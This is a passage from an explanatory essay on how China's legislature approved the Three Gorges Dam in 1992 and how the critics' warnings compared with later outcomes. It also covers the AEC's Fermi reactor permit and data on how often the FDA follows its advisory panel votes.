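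This was an unusually weak endorsement for the NPC. In March 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing* had named the dam as a possible exception to the legislature's habit of approving the Party's proposals. The Economist wrote that the result might have been an overwhelming victory elsewhere, but was "one of the slimmest margins of approval" for any project put before China's parliament. Li Rui and Human Rights Watch both called the opposition unprecedented. The Economist's wording is safer because it allows for other contested votes.

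The 664 delegates who abstained did not necessarily oppose the dam. Qian Guoying, a delegate from Qinghai province, said, "Asked to vote while poorly informed, I have no choice but to abstain." Others may have abstained as a safer way to object, but the totals don't show how many. The 177 votes against are the only firm count of opposition, and there were almost four times as many abstentions.

The Party leadership also left more room for dissent than usual. General Secretary Jiang Zemin gave the customary speech calling on Party members to unify their thinking, but according to Shi and Ji he did not follow the usual practice of requiring them to vote for the dam. Some delegates who abstained might have voted yes if explicitly ordered to.

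### The text of the resolution

The resolution is a single paragraph in the English version published by Probe International, which follows the People's Daily of 4 April. The delegates approved the dam's inclusion in the ten-year programme, based on the State Council's proposal and a report by the NPC's Committee of Financial and Economic Affairs. The resolution does not specify the dam's height, its budget or the number of people to be moved. Lu (2000) points out in *The Initial Program of Storing Water at a 156-Metre Level* that the State Council's motion contained more detail, including a first stage with the water at 156 metres.

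The State Council was to build the dam "at an appropriate time", taking account of the economy and the country's financial and material resources. The delegates did not ask the government to come back for permission to start.

The delegation from Chongqing secured one addition, the line on continued research into "the potential problems that have been identified". The resolution doesn't list these problems, although sediment at Chongqing's harbour was surely among them. It also doesn't name anyone to do the research or give a date for reporting the results.

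Jansen suggests that the long time frame may have been meant to win over critics who wanted only a postponement. The Chinese word for the ten-year programme, *guihua*, usually refers to an early stage of planning a large project, and Jansen did not expect construction to begin soon. Li Peng and other leaders had also assured people that construction would wait until the budget deficit came down. A delegate who agreed with Yao Yilin's position of 1989 could therefore have voted yes in good faith.

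Lu Qinkan, who had refused to sign the official flood-control report, did not believe these assurances. He told The Christian Science Monitor that the water ministry would begin spending $769 million on preparatory work the following year if the NPC approved the dam. He thought the project would be hard to halt after such a large initial investment, even if the country's finances got worse. If he was right, the choice of an "appropriate time" mattered less than it seemed, because the preparations would make it harder to wait.

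### Three readings of the vote

About 97% of the experts in the official assessment had signed its reports, so the delegates did not go against expert opinion as a whole. Sun Yueqi's group had advised against building in the short term, but the delegates put the dam into a programme that ended in 2000. Tian Fang and others who wanted to wait until after that year clearly lost. Most delegates had not seen the dissenting arguments, though, so they can hardly be said to have overruled that advice.

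The Consultative Conference's position in 1992 is also less clear than this reading suggests. At its session that March, 267 members submitted 30 proposals about the dam. Jansen writes that the Conference nevertheless approved the project before the NPC voted. Shi and Ji mention no such approval. If Jansen is right, the NPC delegates went against a group of the Conference's experts but had the support of the Conference itself.

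A more sympathetic reading is that the delegates heard conflicting advice and followed the official experts. Wan Li, the chairman of the NPC's Standing Committee, encouraged them to do so three days before the vote. He cited 40 years of expert assessment, said that the advantages far outweighed the defects, and argued against further debate. Some Guangdong delegates who had leafed through the assessment report said they trusted it because it rested on many years of research. This is reasonable for people who know nothing about hydrology, since members of any legislature have to take most technical findings on trust.

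But these delegates had little chance to compare the official experts' views with anyone else's. Jansen adds that the government limited the debate by treating the dam as a scientific question. A farmer who did not want to leave his land had an interest that sediment calculations could not settle. Officials could acknowledge minority opinions and then dismiss them as scientifically refuted.

Trust in the official experts also does not explain why the vote took place in 1992. Their report had been ready for three years. Their main conclusion had not changed since 1989, but the leadership's position had.

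The evidence therefore best fits the third reading, that the NPC ratified a decision the Party leadership had already made. The State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee had both agreed to the dam before the session opened, and newspapers had told the public that the legislature's approval was a formality. Nothing suggests that the leadership had a plan in case the delegates refused.

The delegates' votes still meant something. Nearly a third of those present withheld their support, and the Chongqing delegation got a line added to the text. Jansen argues that the leaders could not simply ignore opposition, because they wanted the dam to strengthen national unity and their own authority, and a project that most officials or citizens found intolerable would weaken both. In his view, they needed at least a minimal consensus, and a vote could help show that they had one.

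Huang told Dai that the government consulted the NPC so that the legislature would be responsible if anything went wrong, and Human Rights Watch reached much the same conclusion. Zhou Lang, a delegate from Tianjin, asked why the NPC had not examined other major projects, such as the Daya Bay nuclear power station.

The government had planned for years to submit the dam to the NPC. According to Ryder and Barber, the 1984 plan already needed the legislature's approval as part of the next five-year plan. Yao Yilin repeated in 1989 that the project could not start without the NPC's consent. It is understandable to suspect that the vote was meant to spread the blame, but it may have done so without that being its purpose.

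Liu Yuanzhang, a delegate from Anhui, complained that the material had come much too late and that judging the dam in so little time was perfunctory. He supported the dam anyway, citing what he called a long-range view.

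## What followed the vote

### The 156-metre stage

Under the plan behind the 1992 resolution, the builders would first fill the reservoir to 156 metres above sea level and pause there while engineers measured how silt affected the shipping channel and harbours at its upstream end. The pause would also spread out the resettlement. The water would rise to 175 metres only after the pause. According to an annex to the State Council's motion, this plan left room both to advance and to retreat.

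The preliminary design set the pause at six years. Its timetable, reprinted in Three Gorges Probe's *Some Issues Regarding the Preliminary Design of the Three Gorges Project* (1994), has the water reaching 156 metres in 2007 and 175 metres in 2013, with sediment measurements in between.

In November 2000, 55 specialists wrote in *Science and Technology Review* that the builders no longer intended to wait that long. Lu Qinkan drafted the letter, and the signers included Tian Fang and Mao Zhaoxi, then a member of the NPC's Standing Committee. Lu quoted the dam company, the water ministry and the Yangtze planning agency, which all gave 2009 as the date for reaching 175 metres. An official schedule put the rise to 156 metres in late 2006, so the pause would last three years instead of six.

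Lu thought this might teach engineers very little about silt. In an ordinary year the operators release the muddy summer water, so not much silt settles at Chongqing. The danger comes in a great flood, when the dam must hold back muddy water to protect the cities downstream. A useful trial therefore had to include at least one year of serious flooding.

He had some evidence for the danger. In 1988 a Chinese hydraulics institute used a model to test a repeat of the 1954 flood with the reservoir rising to 175 metres. Silt formed a bank 450 metres wide in front of the docks at Jiulongpo, part of Chongqing's port, and almost filled the main channel. Two more years of low summer water did not fully clear the silt. The 1998 flood also carried 17.7% more sediment than the 1954 flood, with only 4.7% more water.

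The shorter pause would not ease resettlement either. About 620,000 of the 1.13 million people to be moved lived low enough to be affected by the 156-metre reservoir. The others, more than 500,000, would have to leave within three years, faster than anyone had been moved before. Lu wanted them to stay until the trial succeeded. At Sanmenxia, officials had moved people from the higher land too early, and more than 100,000 later went back.

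The letter's most technical complaint concerned 22 low openings that carried the river through the dam during construction. The builders planned to seal them with concrete between 2003 and 2005. According to Lu, the dam could then pass 54,840 cubic metres a second at the low summer level, slightly less than the 56,700 that flood operations required. A once-in-a-century flood would raise the reservoir to 162.3 metres and a once-in-a-millennium flood to 170, both above the plan's 156. Installing gates instead of concrete would raise the capacity to 69,000 and flush out more silt. Engineers at Sanmenxia had sealed similar openings and later had to reopen 10 of the 12.

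Lu thought the project would lose little by waiting. With the reservoir at 156 metres, the power station would have the same generators and produce 70 billion kilowatt-hours a year, 17% less than at 175 metres. The reservoir would have only half its final flood storage, but he expected new reservoirs upstream to supply the rest.

### The designers' reply

The Yangtze commission, which had designed the dam, replied in the same journal early in 2001. Wen Fubo and colleagues rejected the idea of keeping the low openings. With the reservoir at 156 metres, water would rush through them at more than 40 metres a second, fast enough to pit the concrete. The openings also straddled joints between blocks of the dam, and stones from the riverbed could get in. Serious damage to one of the 22 openings might endanger the whole structure. The designers said they had already learned from Sanmenxia by giving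 the dam permanent deep outlets.

They also objected to leaving half a million people behind. The new towns stood above 182 metres, and moving only the lower part of an old town would leave both the old town and the new one half finished. If a once-in-a-century flood raised the reservoir to 162.3 metres, it would flood the homes of people still living just above 156 metres. If the operators kept the water lower, they would send the flood downstream.

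Wen and colleagues calculated that after 100 years silt deposits would raise the level of a once-in-a-century flood at Chongqing by 4.79 metres, to about 199 metres, but most of the city lies higher. They expected dredging and changes to the docks to deal with silt in the harbour.

Their answer on the schedule was weaker. They pointed out that the six-year pause was provisional, and that the government would settle its length after looking at resettlement, measured silting and the plans for Chongqing's harbour. They wrote that work was following the approved plan. They did not explain why the builders had already been giving 2009 as the date for raising the reservoir to 175 metres, before anyone could have measured the silting.

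But Lu's proposal had a problem too. Both sides agreed that with the reservoir at 156 metres, the river through central Chongqing would stay in its natural state, so no pause, however long, would have let engineers directly observe what a 175-metre reservoir would do to the harbour. They would have had to measure silt further downstream and rely on models for the rest.

### How the water reached 175 metres

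| Level | Preliminary design | Schedule criticised in 2000 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 metres | 2007 | 2006 | 27 October 2006 |
| 175 metres | 2013 | 2009 | 26 October 2010 |

The reservoir first filled to 135 metres in June 2003. That September, the project's construction committee, headed by Premier Wen Jiabao, formally moved the date for reaching 156 metres from 2007 to 2006 (Three Gorges Probe, *Reservoir to reach 156 metres a year earlier than planned*, 2003). Before the water rose, an inspection found that officials had properly relocated the residents and cleared the debris, according to Three Gorges Probe (2008). Chongqing's development plan scheduled most of the remaining resettlement to finish by the end of 2008, with no pause to wait for results.

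The operators began filling the reservoir towards 175 metres on 28 September 2008, so the previous stage lasted 23 months instead of the six years set in the design. *Sedimentation and regulation technologies in the Three Gorges Reservoir* (Hu and Fang, 2022) puts this start five years ahead of the design. The water reached 172.8 metres that autumn and 171.4 metres in 2009, when a drought left too little water to fill the reservoir.

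Li, Xing and Gao, who work for the company that runs the dam, write in *10 Years of Three Gorges Project's 175-m Trial Impoundment* (2019) that the dam's designers and managers had been looking for ways to shorten the early stages as much as possible. Two findings helped them do so: engineers could observe silting in central Chongqing only if the water rose to at least 172 metres, and the river had been carrying much less sediment since the 1990s.

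The company also stood to make money from raising the water level. Its general manager told Xinhua that reaching 156 metres a year early meant an extra 7.85 billion kilowatt-hours (*Water in Three Gorges reservoir up to 156 meters*, 2006). Guo (2008) reported in *What price the Three Gorges project?* that the company expected the final rise to bring in another 600 million yuan a year, and also reported warnings that silt could make Chongqing's port useless within ten years. Experts quoted by China Daily (2008) replied that the higher level would not cause massive silting.

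The argument about 172 metres is fair and follows from what both sides had said in 2000 and 2001. But a trial at that height could begin only after nearly everyone below 175 metres had left. If silt had blocked the harbour, the operators could still have lowered the water, but not undone the resettlement, which was half of what the pause was meant to protect.

A pause from 2007 to 2013 would also have included the floods of July 2010 and July 2012, which peaked at 70,000 and 71,200 cubic metres a second. Either year might have counted as the flood year Lu asked for, although he cared about the total volume of muddy water as well as the peak flow.

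Nobody outside the government had the power to insist on the pause. The State Council had proposed it, the premier headed the committee that changed the dates, and the State Council approved the rise in 2008. The NPC could have passed another resolution or questioned ministers, but its 1992 resolution gave it no right to approve the next stage. Lu could only write to the decision-makers and ask them to reconsider.

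### Two official verdicts

The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises on technology, published an evaluation in December 2010, less than two months after the reservoir first reached 175 metres. The head of its expert group, Shen Guofang, called the original feasibility study's overall conclusions "completely correct" (Ji 2010, *Chinese Academy of Engineering says Three Gorges project's feasibility study*). The group agreed that building the dam early was better than building it late. It also said the dam's full effects might take years to appear, and listed water quality, landslides and the livelihoods of resettled people as matters to watch.

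Five months later, the government said much the same about the problems, in stronger words. After a meeting on 18 May 2011, the State Council declared that the dam brought great benefits but had caused "urgent problems" with the environment, geological hazards and the welfare of relocated people, as translated in River Resource Hub's *Chinese Government Acknowledges Problems of Three Gorges Dam*. It also admitted that the project had affected shipping, irrigation and water supply downstream, according to Yan (2011) in *Projects to ease impact of Three Gorges Dam*. The target date for curbing the environmental damage was 2020, according to Xinhua's *Protection of environment around Three Gorges Dam* (2011). Qiu (2011) reported in *China admits problems with Three Gorges Dam* that a drought downstream had forced the government to take up the subject.

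Finamore wrote in HuffPost in 2013 that many of these problems had worried the delegates in 1992. She is right about landslides and resettlement. But her list also includes droughts, and the Academy found no necessary link between the dam and the recent extreme droughts in Sichuan and Chongqing. The State Council did not say that building the dam had been a mistake or that delay would have avoided the problems.

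### Cost and resettlement

The project cost more than 200 billion yuan, according to CGTN's *Three Gorges Project gets 'completion acceptance'* (2020). The official assessment used 1986 prices and left out interest, so its estimate of 36.1 billion cannot fairly be compared with the final cost, which was over five times higher. The preliminary design put the cost at 75.1 billion yuan in 1992 prices, 117 billion with interest, and 224 billion if prices also rose by 6% a year. The builders did not do badly against the last of these figures. Pan and Wang had already reported in *Scientific Verification Is the Basis for Correct Decisionmaking of Major Project* (2001) that spending was within the approved estimate. Water Power Magazine reported that national auditors later found about $64 million of avoidable cost, mostly from poor management of bids and construction, but this is very little for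 a project of this size.

The critics were right that the figure shown to the delegates, 57 billion yuan, left out most of what the country would eventually pay. Huang Shunxing had asked about interest and received no answer; it came to more than 40 billion yuan. But the fear that China could not afford the dam proved wrong. Part of the money came from a charge of 0.003 yuan on each kilowatt-hour sold through the national grid, and electricity sales rose greatly as the economy grew.

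The forecast of how many people would be resettled was also fairly close. Planners expected 1.13 million, and officials had moved more than 1.24 million by about 2010, according to Zheng Shouren, an engineer at the Yangtze commission.

What happened to these people afterwards supports the critics more. The Academy's experts found too little farmland for them, high unemployment and slow industrial growth, and suggested moving some of them to richer provinces. Many who had already been sent elsewhere were coming back, and Lu Youmei, a former head of the dam company, called the increase in returning migrants drastic.

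### Silt

The warning about silt is the one that has most clearly failed to come true so far. Chongqing's harbour has not silted up. The upstream end of the reservoir, where the water level rises and falls with the seasons, lost sediment overall between 2003 and 2021, according to Hu and Fang, though their figure includes sand that people dug out of the river. Silt had filled less than 1% of the space reserved for floodwater, or 165 million cubic metres.

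The main reason is that far less sediment arrived. Hu and Fang calculate that the annual sediment inflow from 2003 to 2021 was 70.6% lower than from 1956 to 1990. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dramatic sediment load changes and sedimentation characteristics upstream of the Three Gorges*, attribute more than 90% of the decline in the upper Yangtze to human activity, chiefly dams. Reservoirs on the tributaries had begun trapping silt before 2003. Xiluodu and Xiangjiaba, the two dams that Guo Laixi had wanted to build first, later cut off most of the remaining sediment from the main upstream river.

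Both sides overestimated the sediment. The designers did so because they left future upstream dams out of their calculations. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *The Change Law and Formation Cause of Sediment Erosion and Deposition*, find that silt built up at 103 million tonnes a year over two decades, 30.8% of the amount expected. Lu allowed for three more dams upstream but expected 200 to 300 million tonnes to reach the reservoir each year. The actual average was 144 million, and 116 million after the trial at 175 metres began.

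The original models also wrongly assumed that the finest grains would wash straight through the reservoir, an error that the low inflow has concealed. These grains clump together and sink, and less than a quarter of the incoming sediment has left through the dam. If the old inflow of about 490 million tonnes a year had continued and the reservoir had trapped the same share, it would have gained about 375 million tonnes a year, somewhat more than the forecast of roughly 334 million. This estimate is rough because the operators would probably have run a muddier reservoir differently. They now keep the water higher in summer, partly because there is less silt to flush out.

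Lu's worst case, a great flood that filled the reservoir to 175 metres, has also not occurred. Between 2009 and 2018, flood operations never raised the level above 164.6 metres. *The analysis on reservoir sediment deposition and downstream river channel scouring* (Lu, Huang and Wang, 2011) concluded that silting was within the forecasts but that eight years of measurements were too few for a firm comparison. Two decades of measurements now make the Chongqing warning look much less likely to prove right, but a flood like the one in 1870 would still test it.

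Below the dam, the river carries too little sediment. At Yichang it carried 491.8 million tonnes a year before 2003 and 36.1 million a year from 2003 to 2017. Fan Zengsheng, a delegate, had warned that sediment would increase at the river's mouth, but it decreased.

### Landslides and earthquakes

Sun Yueqi's group had warned that the reservoir could set off bank collapses and landslides. In its evaluation, the Academy acknowledged that both had increased after the reservoir filled. It expected the danger of landslides, and of the giant waves they can cause, to be greatest in the three to five years after the water reached 175 metres.

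Zheng gave a more reassuring account in 2011. He wrote that only small, scattered slides had occurred since filling began and that the largest earthquake had a magnitude of 4.1, below the predicted maximum of 5.5. His employer had designed the dam, so he was partly assessing his own institution's work, but the earthquake figures are easy to check and give little support to fears of a disaster. The Academy also concluded that the reservoir did not trigger the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake.

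The landslide warning was therefore right about the hazard, though no landslide has destroyed the dam or made the reservoir unusable. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Three Gorges Reservoir geological safety research receives final review* (2022) describes a further study, begun in 2021, of landslide waves and the long-term safety of towns along the reservoir.

### Shipping, floods and power

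Sun had expected silt and the dam itself to obstruct shipping, but freight through the locks reached 141 million tonnes in 2018, nearly eight times the highest figure for this stretch of river before the dam, and transport costs fell by a third, according to Li and colleagues. Traffic passed 100 million tonnes in 2011, 19 years earlier than the designers had expected. Duan (2021) reports in *Sediment Measurement for the Three Gorges Project* that by 2019 traffic was 46% above the locks' design capacity. Fan's other warning, about longer waits at the locks, is plausible at that level of traffic, but freight totals do not measure waiting time.

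The dam has reduced floods from upstream. In July 2010, inflow to the reservoir peaked at 70,000 cubic metres a second, and the operator released no more than 40,900. It held back floodwater 45 times between 2009 and 2018. These are the operator's own figures, and they do not show how much damage the water would otherwise have done. They also have no bearing on Sun's argument about the downstream tributaries. The dam's supporters were most concerned about a repeat of the 1870 flood, which has not happened.

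Electricity is the supporters' clearest success. They had promised about 84 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the station averaged about 90 billion from 2009 to 2018, helped by six generators added to the original plan. Output still depends on rainfall, and it fell from nearly 112 billion in 2020 to about 79 billion in 2022. Sun's warning of a ten-year wait for the first power was accurate, because preparations began in 1993 and the first generators started in July 2003.

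### Water and wildlife

Some members of the assessment's ecology group had thought the dam would do more harm than good. The record on pollution partly supports them. The Academy found that the water was generally good in the main channel but had deteriorated significantly in the tributaries, with some types of pollution that the original study had not properly considered. Officials had built many sewage plants around the reservoir. Zheng wrote that the plants were basically working normally, but Chen Fei, general manager of the company that runs the dam, had said a few months earlier that many were not operating at all.

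The effect on wildlife is harder to judge. The operators have released extra water in May and June to help fish spawn, and Li and colleagues report a large increase in spawning at one site. This is evidence that the releases can help, but it does not show how the fish would have fared without the dam. Pollution, fishing, shipping and dozens of other dams have also changed the river over the same years. Whether the dam has done "more harm than good" also depends partly on how one values a fish population against a supply of electricity.

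### Judging the advice by the outcome

A good result does not prove that the advice to delay was wrong, because advisers can use only what they know at the time and chance decides part of the outcome. In 1992 the planners put the river's average sediment load at about 530 million tonnes a year, and nobody knew when the large upstream dams would be finished. When the State Council let the water rise in September 2008, it had well over a decade of lower sediment measurements. Cutting the pause short was better supported by then than in the 1990s, when the builders first adopted the date of 2009.

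Suppose engineers in 2008 had seen a one-in-ten chance that the higher reservoir would ruin Chongqing's harbour. Waiting until 2013 would have cost about 3 billion yuan by the company's revenue figure, or about 14 billion by Lu's estimate of the lost power at the preliminary design's price. Waiting would have been worthwhile if losing the harbour would cost more than 30 billion yuan on the lower figure, or 140 billion on the higher. Even then, there was a nine-in-ten chance that the harbour would have survived without the delay and the people who advised waiting would have looked foolish.

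This calculation leaves out the weaker flood protection during the wait. It also assumes that waiting would have revealed the danger in time, which is doubtful at 156 metres. Both are reasons to question Lu's advice regardless of how the harbour turned out.

If Pan Jiazheng was right that the dam's opponents made the research more thorough, some of their predictions may have failed because their warnings led engineers to take precautions.

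A dam begun in 2001 would have flooded the same valleys and probably displaced more people, since the number living below the planned waterline had already grown by 16% between 1985 and 1991. The polluted tributaries and the shortage of farmland therefore do not prove that delay would have been right either.

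## Two older cases: the Fermi reactor and American drug panels

A single case like the Three Gorges Dam can't show how often decision-makers ignore expert warnings, or what makes them listen when no rule obliges them to. American regulators of nuclear power and medicines have left better records. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) let a company start building a reactor near Detroit, although its own safety committee thought there wasn't enough evidence that the reactor would be safe. The dispute led to a new law and a Supreme Court ruling. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked panels to vote on hundreds of drugs, and researchers have counted how often it followed the votes.

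### The safety committee's letter

A group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, wanted to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, which turns a common form of uranium into plutonium and so makes at least as much fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool the reactor.

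Engineers had little experience with such reactors. In November 1955 the core of a small government breeder in Idaho partly melted during an experiment. *Insuring Against Catastrophe* describes the accident and is part of the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. A reactor is easier to control if the nuclear reaction slows down as the core gets hotter. In the Idaho reactor, heat had bent the fuel rods and sped up the reaction.

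The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts, wanted proof that this could not happen in the Fermi reactor. Its letter of 6 June 1956 said there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at the site without danger to the public. The committee doubted that experiments could answer its questions before the planned start in 1959 or 1960, though it did not call the design unsafe. It said the AEC might have to build a true prototype first.

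The letter was a compromise between members who disagreed about how likely the experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on the reactor, was about 95% confident that they would, while some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide how much risk to accept.

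### The permit

The AEC's job was to both promote and regulate nuclear power. On 28 June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the reactor's groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to issue the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safety committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee.

On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a construction permit, with Murray against. The AEC's staff agreed with the committee that there was too little information, but expected the company and the AEC to obtain the rest before the reactor was ready to run. Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but argued that waiting might delay an important programme. Murray asked for the press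 release to mention the split vote, and his colleagues refused.

The AEC's permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it, so it is slightly too simple to say that the AEC overruled its committee. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told the other members a week later that the AEC had "not gone against the advice of the Committee", because the AEC had tied its research programme to the project. Unlike the Chinese resolution of 1992, the approval carried a real condition, since the company could finish the reactor and still fail to get an operating licence. But the AEC itself would judge whether the company had met the condition.

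### The fight over publication

Senator Clinton Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. When he asked for the full letter, the AEC sent it but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", and his staff sent it back. The AEC refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan.

Officials feared that advisers would be less frank if they expected their opinions to be published. They also worried that readers would misunderstand a letter written partway through a negotiation. These are reasonable concerns, and most members of the safety committee did not want regular publication either. But in October the commissioners discovered that Harold Price, the official in charge of licensing, had given the company a copy of the letter in June. They then released it. They had withheld it from the governor for nearly three months while the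 company had a copy.

By then three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo had petitioned for a hearing. They had political motives too, since they favoured publicly owned power plants, and Anderson had encouraged them to act. Their petition led to the first public hearing on the safety of an American reactor, which ran on and off from January to August 1957 and filled 3,919 pages of transcript. Four members of the safety committee testified that they stood by the letter.

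The hearing forced the AEC to answer its advisers in writing but did not stop construction. Price warned the AEC's consultants that they might break conflict-of-interest laws by testifying, and no nuclear expert testified voluntarily for the unions. The commissioners did not issue their first decision until December 1958. They kept the permit in force and promised not to license the reactor until the committee's questions had been answered "to the satisfaction of the Commission", though not necessarily to that of the committee.

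### The 1957 reform

Anderson used the dispute to change the law. Reactor builders wanted a bill under which the government would cover up to $500 million of damage from an accident, on top of private insurance. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois unless the bill passed. Anderson added his own amendments, and the AEC accepted them to get the rest of the bill.

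The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1957, made the safety committee a statutory body. The committee now had to review every application for a power or test reactor, and its reports became public. The AEC also had to hold a public hearing on each application.

Representative Chet Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the AEC to license any reactor after an adverse report. The House rejected his amendment overwhelmingly. Congress considered giving the reviewers a veto, but instead made their reports public and gave them a permanent place in the process.

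The committee was reporting under the new law within about two months, when it wrote a letter on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, 1957). In August 1958 it tentatively concluded that the site of a reactor planned for Piqua, also in Ohio, was unsuitable (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio*, 1958). Nine months later the sponsors submitted a revised plan, according to a second letter on Piqua (1959). They may have had other reasons to revise it, but they clearly still needed to persuade the committee, even though it had no power to refuse them.

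The law did not address the problem that the AEC both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry. Midway through the Fermi hearing, the agency had signed a contract to give the project up to $4.45 million in research and other help, but Congress refused to fund it. Price and the AEC's general counsel opposed a separate regulator, arguing that safety staff needed daily contact with the agency's scientists and would be hard to recruit without it. Congress did not split the agency until 1974.

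### The Supreme Court and the fuel melt

The unions took the permit to court. In June 1960 an appeals court ruled two to one that it was illegal, because the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this a year later by seven votes to two, holding in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961) that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. The AEC needed reasonable assurance of safety at the start, but could leave its definitive finding until the company applied to run the reactor. The court did not rule on whether the reactor was safe.

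Justice William Douglas wrote in his dissent that once a company has spent millions on a reactor, the momentum favours the company over the public. Lu Qinkan made much the same argument about preparatory spending on the Three Gorges Dam. The unions had raised Douglas's point earlier, and the AEC had answered in 1959 that the company knew it might never get a licence and was risking its own money. That was true of the company, but the AEC had also committed its reputation and part of its research programme to the reactor.

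In October 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed a request to run the reactor at no more than 1 megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its planned power (*Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)*, 1962). The company raised the power in later years.

On 5 October 1966 some of the fuel melted because a metal plate had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Nobody was hurt, and the containment kept the radioactive material out of the surrounding area. More than three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was still reviewing preparations for a restart, according to its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

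The 1966 accident fits a separate warning from Brooks much better than it fits the committee's letter, which had focused on a different danger, the effect of heat on the reaction. Brooks had written in 1956 that new technologies always produce surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that a prototype was the best way to find them. But the AEC's staff had also expected gaps in knowledge to appear, and had predicted that the containment would keep them from endangering the public, as it did in 1966.

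### How a drug panel votes

Before the FDA approves a new drug, it may ask an advisory committee for an opinion. The agency has more than 30 such committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Most members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, and others represent patients and consumers. The FDA checks members for financial conflicts of interest.

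The meetings are open to the public by law, with rare exceptions. The company and the FDA's reviewers present the evidence, and members of the public can usually speak. The panel then votes on questions the FDA has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the majority's answer becomes the recommendation.

FDA officials decide after a panel votes, and they can lawfully go against the vote. They also choose whether to call a meeting and how to word the question. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, the FDA asked panels whether approval should wait for the results of clinical trials. Both panels voted to wait, but the agency approved both drugs before the results arrived.

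### How often the FDA follows the vote

The fullest count comes from Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. They examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. In 298 cases, they could compare a clear vote with what the agency did. The agency had followed 262 of those votes (88%) by November 2022.

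For votes on new drugs, the rate depends on how long one waits:

| Panel's vote | Followed one year later | Followed by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The last column leaves out eight early votes because a second vote on the same drug replaced them. In six of those cases, the panel first opposed the drug and later supported it.

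After one year, the FDA had followed unfavourable votes about as often as favourable ones. By the end of the study it had approved a third of the drugs that panels had opposed, but it had not necessarily ignored those warnings. The median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, long enough for a company to produce new evidence. Unfavourable votes were often followed by delay, which is all that many Three Gorges critics had asked for. The weakness is that the FDA usually did not consult the panel again, so its members could not say whether the new evidence was good enough.

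An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), covered 2008 to 2015. It found that the FDA went against 22% of recommendations in 376 voting meetings, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. When the FDA and a panel disagreed over a new product, the FDA tended to be stricter. Daval and colleagues found the opposite by the end of their study, but most of the difference comes from timing, because Zhang and colleagues stopped counting after a year. The FDA was also usually stricter in the one-year figures above, where 22 of the 30 disagreements concern drugs that the panel supported and the FDA had not approved.

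The agency was less strict about safety measures for products already on sale. Zhang and colleagues counted 27 votes on such measures. The FDA did not follow 13 of them, and in 12 of those cases it did less than the panel wanted, according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA followed 23 of 26 safety votes in their later period. Their study allowed the agency more time to act, which may explain part of the difference.

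Panels supported 69% of the new drugs in the one-year figures, and the FDA approved 63%. If the two had decided independently at those rates, they would have agreed about 55% of the time, but they actually agreed 86% of the time. The votes clearly help predict the FDA's decisions, but the agreement doesn't show that the votes influenced the agency. The panel may have persuaded the FDA, or both may have read the same evidence in the same way. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might arrange a meeting to favour the answer it wants.

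### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA ignoring a panel concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. The company later found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, but not in the other.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its panel whether the more favourable trial could be the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voting members said no, and the other was uncertain. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* describes this as ten votes against approval, which is the right conclusion, though the question was narrower.

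The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 on different grounds. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged this reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the panel to vote on that argument. Three panel members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who said the approval might be the worst decision of its kind he could remember. He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so its authors were not neutral about this case, although anyone can check their counts against public records.

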